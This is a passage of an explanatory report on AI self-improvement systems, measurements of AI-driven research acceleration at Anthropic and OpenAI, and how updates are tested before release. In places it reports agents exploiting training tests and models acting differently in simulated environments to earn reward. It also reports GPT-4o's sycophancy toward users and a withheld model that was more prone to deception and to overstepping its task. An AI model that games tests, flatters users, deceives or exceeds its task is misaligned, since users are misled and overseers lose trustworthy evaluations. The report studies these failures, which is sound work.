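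The rate fell from 55 percent (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 39 percent at step 47 and 32 percent (12 cases) at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39 percent (15 cases). The improvement over the starting agent is encouraging, but a lead of three cases over the human-built one could easily be chance. The measure also counts honest mistakes, since an agent can write a kernel that fails in training without deliberately exploiting the test. Nobody has shown which rewrite lowered the rate. One candidate is a line the final agent adds to every coding prompt to remind the model that hidden data will decide the score.

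### Did AIDE² become a better improver?

People still chose the two models for the eight-day run, Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash for the inner one, and kept them the same throughout. They also set the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite.

The human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites. Each accepted agent became the next one for the outer loop to edit but never did the editing itself, so the run was not recursive, despite the paper's title.

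The researchers tested a recursive version separately. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and the human-built agent in charge for three more, all starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to conclude anything from this. A firmer answer would need many more runs, each with its own outside tests, which they judged too expensive.

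So far, the evidence for recursive gains is much stronger when the first improver is poor. In *Hyperagents*, the evolved improver easily beat a starting improver that could barely produce a working agent. AIDE² was compared with a strong improver that engineers had refined for two years, and did not clearly beat it.

### Why the winner needs a fresh test

A system that picks the best of many variants tends to pick lucky ones. Suppose 100 variants are equally good and each gets a score with random noise. The highest score will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true level. The figure is about 1.5 with 10 variants and 3.2 with 1,000, so a longer search makes the problem worse.

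The bug-fixing agent shows how large this effect can be. If its old version has a 62 percent chance of fixing each job, its score on 100 jobs will vary between tests with a standard deviation of about 4.9. Suppose the agent then tests 100 new versions of itself, each with one change that has no effect. The best-scoring version will fix about 62 + 2.5 × 4.9 = 74 jobs, more than the 70 fixed with the useful time check. On 100 fresh jobs, that same version will fix about 62.

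Testing on 400 jobs instead of 100 would halve the noise, and the best of the useless versions would then score about 68 percent. In practice, some versions really are better than others, so the winner's lead usually comes from both quality and luck. If the versions' true quality varies as much as the noise does, about half of that lead is real.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot look like an example. The starting agent scored 14.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search and 14.2 percent on the full benchmark, but the winning agent dropped from 38.0 to 30.7 percent. Its improvement over the starting agent was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

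Hiding the scores does not solve this problem. AIDE² hid them from the research agent, but the outer loop used them to choose the winner, so a lucky score could still get a rewrite accepted. If 100 agents were equally good and the first scored about average, the grades would need a standard deviation of about 0.03 for luck alone to explain a rise of 0.075. Whatever the true noise was, the four outside benchmarks are better evidence than the grade, because the system did not use them to choose anything.

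A version that wins by luck also harms later rounds of self-improvement. The next round edits that version, and better versions may later be rejected because they score below its inflated result. A developer can limit the harm by retesting the current best version and its challenger on new tasks before replacing one with the other. Each comparison needs new tasks, because repeatedly using the same ones to choose between versions favors those that happen to do well on them.

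### Changing the weights

None of the agents described so far changed their model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine team considered letting the agent rewrite its own training program, but left this for later because training large models is expensive. Small models are cheap enough to experiment on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used them to build SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data.

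In one experiment, a model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A training program then trains the model on those statements. To save time, it updates a small set of added weights rather than all the original ones. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again, which tests whether the statements were good training data.

Besides learning the content of the passages, the model learns to write better training data. It produces several lists for each passage, and a separate copy of the model trains on each one. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the copy does better than before and 0 otherwise. For the passages, only the list that produces the largest improvement earns the reward. The system then trains the model to write more lists like the rewarded ones, and repeats the process.

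Training the model on data it generated itself raised its accuracy on these questions from 33.5 to 47.0 percent. Training it on data generated by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, produced a slightly smaller gain.

In a second experiment, a model with about a billion weights solved visual puzzles after training on a few examples of each. It chose the training settings and how to vary the examples, such as by rotating or flipping them. After learning to make these choices, it produced a correct solution in 72.5 percent of attempts, up from 20 percent. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. The best settings designed by people still produced better results.

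SEAL's main weakness is forgetting. As the model took in one passage after another, its accuracy on questions about earlier passages declined. The reward doesn't discourage this because it measures only how well the model learned the latest passage. Adding old questions to the reward would help the model retain only what those questions cover. The method also takes a lot of computation, since judging a single list requires training and testing a copy of the model.

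People still supplied the questions, the correct answers and the training method. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a model could in principle write any program for updating itself, including one that changes its scaffold. But the follow-up also limits the model to choosing training data and settings, because there are too many possible updates to build and evaluate them all.

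Other newer methods need people to supply fewer correct answers. Niu and colleagues describe systems that sample many answers to a question, take the most common one as correct and train the model on it. Like self-grading, this can reinforce the model's consistent mistakes.

Agents have also begun to automate parts of training new models. Srikanth and colleagues list recent systems that generate training data, select data for the first and largest stage of training, or use finished models to help train better ones. Some newer systems adjust weights and scaffold together. In SEAL, a model helps to update itself on a small scale. None of these systems is an agent that retrains the large model it runs on and then uses the result to do the next round of training.

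### Choosing changes without running tasks

Testing M variants on N tasks takes M × N runs, so testing 100 variants on 60 tasks would take 6,000. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could choose good changes just by reading the code.

The ELITE system studies an agent's current code and proposes several improvements. It builds each one in its own copy of the agent, then compares the results to see which changes would work well together, which duplicate each other and which conflict. It then writes a single new version that combines the best compatible changes. Simple automatic checks confirm that the new version starts, can use its tools and has changed only permitted files. If a check fails, the old version stays in place. ELITE never measures whether a new version solves more tasks.

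On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, ELITE raised the agent's success rate from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. On the same tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later design that chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, reached 88.3 percent. Each task is worth 1.7 points, so the differences between the three systems come to one or two tasks. ELITE was 8.8 times faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times faster than the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

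This suggests that a capable model can recognise many useful changes to an agent's code without trying them. Models judged finished solutions badly in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, but judging a bug fix, for example, means deciding whether that particular fix works. ELITE only needs to choose changes that help on average, and a better editing tool is likely to help with almost any task.

Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks. Even with the checks, the method does not entirely remove the need for a benchmark. The researchers know that ELITE works because they ran the finished agent on SWE-bench Pro. ELITE could not detect whether a new version that passed every check solved fewer tasks than the old one.

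### Letting the evaluators improve

Some work has no benchmark. Although a program can test whether code runs, none can establish whether a research paper is good. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators alongside the agents they judge. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

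The system works in periods, and within each period the same AI reviewer grades every agent so that the grades are comparable. Meanwhile, the system develops rival reviewers and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it scores better on those examples. If one does, the system deletes all the grades that depended on the old reviewer, because mixing two reviewers' standards would make the agents' scores meaningless.

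The fixed examples limit how much harm a bad replacement can do. If every reviewer's measured score is within η of its true score, the test might overrate the new reviewer by up to η and underrate the old one by up to η, so the new one can be at most 2η worse. For example, if measurements are accurate to within 3 points, a replacement can lower the true score by at most 6 points.

The approach also helps where tests already exist. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, a search using only the benchmark's tests produced an agent that solved 75.0 percent of held-out tasks. Adding a code reviewer that itself improved raised this to 82.1 percent. The gain on Polyglot was smaller, from 69.9 to 71.7 percent, but the search also used less computing power. Most of the accepted changes edited code that the coding agent and the reviewer shared, so work on one often helped the other.

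For research papers, Iacob and colleagues used the system to correct a known bias toward AI-written work. The comparison system improved its writers but kept its evaluators fixed, and one of its reviewers accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. In the new system, whenever a reviewer was replaced, the AI-written papers it had accepted became extra test cases, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, about 30 percent, and agreed with the real verdicts 80 percent of the time. But half the human papers in the set had been good enough for the conference, so the rates were similar partly because the reviewer was too harsh on both groups. By rewarding those rejections, the system also treated the AI-written papers as deserving rejection, although no human reviewer had read them.

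The same problem makes the results for paper-writing agents hard to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of papers from the best agent, compared with 21.8 percent from the agent that the comparison system produced. The best agent's papers were more convincing to AI reviewers, but they may not have been better research.

The best agent for writing mathematical proofs averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and a pipeline designed by people averaged 4.07. When the researchers removed the system's own grader, which had developed alongside the agent, from the grading panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08, so the agent's apparent lead depended on that grader.

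Although the evaluators change, this is still bounded self-improvement in Chen and colleagues' sense, because a fixed set of outside judgments determines which evaluator replaces the current one. That set can be much smaller and cheaper than a full benchmark of the work itself, which extends the method to fields where people have already judged many examples. Chen and colleagues separate checking work from the earlier problem of choosing what is worth working on. To make that choice, a system would need a record of which research questions turned out to matter, and that can take years to find out.

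## How much of AI development does AI already do?

At the leading AI companies, AI now does much of the daily work of building AI, while people choose the goals and judge the results. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, and did none of it entirely on its own. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Some of it measures how much of the work AI does, and some measures how fast the models improve. A company can hand a lot of work to AI without producing better models any sooner.

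### Anthropic's automation index

The figure of a quarter comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company used Claude for most of the work of rating a sample of its research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (AI adds nothing) to AL5 (AI does the task on its own).

*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the measurements, gives the breakdown for August. Claude led 26 percent of the work (AL4), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none reached AL5. So roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where a person still makes the decisions. About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

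The rise since February may look steeper than the improvement in Claude's abilities. If Claude needed direction at ten points in a task in February and at two in August, the task could jump from AL3 to AL4 in a single month even though Claude had improved steadily. Many similar tasks could move to AL4 at about the same time.

Another problem is that Claude rated Claude's work, and models tend to overrate their own results. Suppose Claude really led 20 percent of the work, another 70 percent was at AL3, and the judge wrongly promoted one in ten of those AL3 tasks. The index would then be 27 percent, and about a quarter of that would be error. But the same error should have raised the February figure too, and that was under 1 percent, so a constant bias can't explain much of the rise unless very little work had reached AL3 by February. A bias that grew as Claude's reports became more polished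 could explain more of it.

Park notes that a third party or another company's model would have to check the judge. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

### Tests of research skill

AI's share of the work is not the same as its share of the progress, because choosing a training method may take an afternoon and matter more than a month of coding. Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes three experiments that help distinguish carrying out research from directing it.

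Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People decide everything in this test except the method. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

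The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all started from the same code. The human figure measures what a person can do in a working day, so it doesn't show how far a team could get in a month.

The project on weak supervisors left much more to the agents. They had to find a way for a weaker model to train a stronger one without giving it correct answers. Anthropic scored each method by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

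(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. For example, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling were 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing.

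If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents had about ten times as many hours. They could try far more ideas against the same scoring rule, which made them more likely to pick a method that suited only that experiment. This may be why the result transferred poorly to production-scale models, though the change in model size could also explain it. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same budget and score their methods on a model neither had used.

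The third experiment tested judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, such as following a wrong lead about why a training run kept crashing. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The model won 51 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 percent with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

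These were moments when the person was already known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers chose badly half the time, a model with these success rates would have the better idea about 42 percent of the time. It would have the better idea more often than not only if researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The experiment also compared suggestions without carrying them out, so it can't show how much time a better suggestion would have saved.

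Claude has become better at everyday engineering problems, even vague ones. In May 2026 it succeeded in 76 percent of the most open-ended coding sessions, as judged by another Claude, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, when the work would normally take two or three days. The engineer had told Claude little about the problem, but had still chosen which problem to solve.

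### METR's assessment of the pace

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied whether all this help makes models improve faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at the company ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

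The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Indexes of this kind estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. This puts models on one scale even when they took different tests, as long as enough models took both old and new ones. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, while most of the models in it come from Epoch AI's public data, so the overlap that links them is thin.

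METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

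The estimate depends heavily on the choice of models, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case including the others could hide a real acceleration at Anthropic.

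*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its old one. The internal models are evidence against an explanation that the public models alone could support, in which Anthropic made a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A jump may not happen again, so this version implies slower progress from now on than a lasting rise to 1.9 would.

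METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If the share is 80 percent, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, so without AI's help the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

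Faster progress is weak evidence that AI is causing it, because progress has sped up this much before. The best score on Epoch AI's public index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code until early 2025, so AI can't have done much of the work behind that change there. METR's case for crediting AI with the recent speedup therefore has to rest on other evidence.

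The public can't see most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of what METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR could say which of its conclusions depended on redacted material, but it adds that much of this material could plausibly be read in several ways. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders can debate the estimate of 1.9 but mostly have to trust METR on the 80 percent figure.

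Tests of public models also point to faster progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. That length has reached as much as 27 hours and now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in an earlier trend. These results, also from METR, again mostly concern software tasks with clear answers, so they don't show whether the acceleration extends to less clearly defined work.

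### How much faster do people work?

Companies often measure AI's contribution by the amount of code it writes. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

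Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from the code figure how much faster Anthropic's researchers work, though others at METR disagree with the result. A comment on Kwa's post shows why it is hard to infer the speedup from code output alone. Suppose coding took half of everyone's time, and the amount of code and other work per project stays the same. If AI made coding instantaneous, people could finish twice as many projects, so code output would only double. If code output instead rises eightfold, either AI has sped up the other work too or projects now contain more code. If AI had sped up only the coding, each project would contain at least four times as much code as before.

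Much of the extra code may have little value. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued in 2025 that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it so easy to produce low-value code. But some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Nobody at Anthropic had planned to spend that long on them, though, so they didn't save the company four years of work.

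In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff about their output on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since other research by METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) judged that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

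Even an accurate figure for how much faster staff work would not measure the pace of AI progress, because better models also require computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work for the rate of progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

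1. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods. Let c be the yearly growth from larger runs and s the growth from better methods, both measured as logarithms so that they add up. If c stays the same, total growth can double only if growth from methods rises from s to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times as fast. When c is between half of s and all of s, that means 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.
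2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing. With computing unchanged, labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the help they need today is 10 times.

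Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But informal reports have the same problems as surveys, and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on its second step. That step would require 8 to 27 times as much labour if labour counted for only a third of discovery, but about 3 to 5 times as much if it counted for two-thirds.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Anthropic stated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and estimates about 5 times. By its reading, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8.

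| Source of the estimate | Labour speed-up that would double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | about 8 times |
| Cotra | about 10 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research understands its statement | about 40 times |

If Redwood Research's estimate is right, a true speed-up of 4 times in March would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its progress. Redwood Research doubted that Mythos had helped that much and asked for more credible measurements. METR's later estimate of a doubling makes a large speed-up more plausible for October, when staff had stronger models, but it doesn't show that the March survey was right. METR's estimate is also hard to reconcile with a required speed-up of 40 times, which is far more than staff reported even informally.

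### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On Epoch AI's scale, that description fits AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely people direct the work. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to decide it had met the goal.

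By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure counts how long agents run, so an agent that works all day and fails counts as much as one that succeeds. People can also run several agents on the same problem and keep one result. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that each researcher had the equivalent of three colleagues. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks. Its staff still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

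In November OpenAI published a follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on where its agents do well and badly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent computing a day, which would come to almost $6 million over a working year.

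These results help clarify the September announcement. A system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon. If a project consisted of three such afternoon tasks, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, an agent working alone would finish it only about 10 percent of the time. The same agent could be very useful with a person to catch each failure and restart the work, and OpenAI's definition of an intern includes such a person.

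In November 2026, Epoch AI similarly found that none of the models it tested met its standard for an employee on real work. This is consistent with Anthropic's index, because a model can lead a task under supervision without being reliable enough to do an employee's job.

### Who publishes the figures

Anthropic has a financial interest in how people read its figures, because in 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a company whose research seems to be speeding up. Cotra quotes a statement from the filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

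Anthropic also has reasons not to exaggerate. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a share filing, and reports of fast progress invite stricter oversight. Anthropic's public risk report in August may even have understated the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

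Google DeepMind has released less information about how much of its own research AI does. It did report in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by trial and error, had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 percent faster. This shortened the whole training run by only 1 percent, because the kernel accounted for a small part of it.

Even less is public about the leading Chinese developers. Anyone can test the models they release, but test scores don't reveal whether people or AI built them. METR's estimate of 1.4 is for all developers together, so it can't show how fast any one of Anthropic's rivals is speeding up, or why.

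## How does a self-made update reach users?

At a large company, a change that raises an agent's score usually has to pass several checks before it replaces the version people are using, and it can be sent back at any of them. After release, the company monitors the new version and keeps the old one ready for a rollback. AI can do much of the work at each stage, while people decide what counts as a pass and what to do when the evidence is mixed.

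The table follows an update such as the bug-fixing agent's time check. Regression tests check that old abilities still work.

| Stage | What can run automatically | What a person decides | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | A model reads the change for bugs and security holes | Whether the change is worth having | Faults that depend on code elsewhere |
| Regression tests | Old and new versions do the same jobs | Which abilities to test, and how large a drop to accept | Loss of an ability that no test covers |
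| Safety tests | Simulated attacks and risky requests | Which failures block a release | Behaviour that appears only in real use |
| Internal deployment | Logs and alerts on staff use | Who gets access, and when to suspend it | Problems that customers have and staff don't |
| Staged release | Random assignment of users and comparison of results | What to measure, and how long to wait | Rare failures, and harmful behaviour that users like |
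| Monitoring | Alarms on errors and complaints | Whether a pattern is a fault or normal variation | Slow changes, and harm that nobody reports |
| Rollback | Restoring the old version after an alarm | Whether the harm justifies it | Effects outside the system |

### Review and testing

At Anthropic, Claude checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the main codebase. Looking back at earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, the company found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so automated review does help. But if the number of serious bugs has grown in line with the eightfold rise in code per engineer, catching a third of them would still let more than five times as many reach users as before. Anthropic also reports that human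 review has become a bottleneck, which makes it tempting to rely on the automated reviewer alone.

Some faults get past both human and automated reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save computing. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Several human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it, and Anthropic took 15 days to fix it.

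Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code, along with the related code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Automated review may therefore improve as models do, although a single bug is weak evidence.

Regression tests can miss a fault even when the change is tiny. Also in April, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Weeks of internal testing found no loss of ability. After the release, the company ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

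Running more tests before release would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. If a company ran 100 independent tests and each had a 5 percent chance of showing a drop by luck, a harmless update would fail about five, so someone has to decide which drops matter. The tests should also differ from those used to select the update, since it may have scored well on those by luck.

Some teams have made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product in five months with agents writing all the code, about a million lines including the tests. The team merged roughly 1,500 changes. Agents review one another's work, often merge their own changes, and ask a person only when a decision needs judgement. Few checks can block a change, because with so many changes the team considers waiting worse than correcting mistakes later.

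That reasoning suits a product that a few hundred colleagues use, where a bad change can be removed the next day. Fixing mistakes still took time, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until it gave agents that job too. The reasoning also doesn't apply to changes that can do lasting harm in a day.

### Safety tests

Companies can automate most safety tests, but people choose which results can stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also worked on tests for deception and hallucination, where a model states invented facts, but used them mainly to track progress. It promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

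By September 2026 OpenAI had confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a leading model, because it fell short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its task. An automatic rule could also have blocked the model, but only if people had first decided how much deception was too much.

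A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, explains that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then try tricks that earn more reward in the simulation.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by simulating how a new model would behave after launch. According to AI Brief (2026), a news digest, the company analysed about 1.3 million past conversations, and its predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the method predicted 10 failures in 100,000 conversations, the true figure would be between about 7 and 15 roughly half the time. Past conversations can't be used to predict what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked.

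### Staff first, then a few users

Internal deployment exposes a model to real work before customers have it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model built for long tasks that the company had given staff for limited use. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Before restoring limited access, it also began monitoring whole sequences of actions rather than single steps and gave users more control.

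This gate worked, but only after the failures had happened inside the company. Internal use also misses problems when staff have a different version of the product than customers do. After its April faults, Anthropic decided that more of its staff should use the exact version customers get.

In a staged release, the company then gives the update to a small, usually random, group of customers and compares them with everyone else. Software can run this comparison, called an A/B test, and widen the release automatically, but the result still depends on what the company measures.

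In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Each part of the update had looked beneficial by itself, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the parts made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

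A bigger A/B test wouldn't have helped. Sycophancy can raise approval, so with more users OpenAI would only have measured more precisely how much people liked being flattered. Human oversight didn't prevent the mistake either, because the people who weighed the testers' doubts against the figures gave the figures more weight.

### How much evidence does a release need?

Even when a company can recognise a failure, it needs a lot of trials to show that the failure is rare. Suppose each request has the same independent chance p of failing. The chance of seeing no failures in n requests is

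(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95 percent confidence, is the p that makes this expression equal 0.05. For small p, that gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A company that sees no failures in 1,000 trials can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is under 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure. A person who spent one minute checking each trial would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

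A busy service can collect these trials much faster. If it handles 10 million requests a day, releasing the update to 1 percent of its traffic provides 100,000 trials a day, or 300,000 in three days. Even then, a failure rate just under 1 in 100,000 would mean almost 100 failures a day after full release. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, which could range from a clumsy sentence to a deleted database.

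The calculation assumes that the company detects every failure. If its monitoring catches only one in ten, a clean record supports a failure rate below 30/n, and the same release needs thirty days instead of three.

It also assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. The bug-fixing agent's time check, for example, would fail repeatedly on the project with ten-minute tests. If 300,000 requests come from 3,000 customers and a fault depends on the customer, the useful number of trials is closer to 3,000. A clean result then shows only that the fault affects fewer than about 1 customer in 1,000. The Claude Code bug needed an hour of inactivity, so no number of short, fresh sessions would have triggered it.

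Most services already have some failures, so the company has to detect an increase. Suppose the old version fails on 1 percent of requests and the new one on 1.1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the company would need about 160,000 requests on each version.

### Models that retrain on live use

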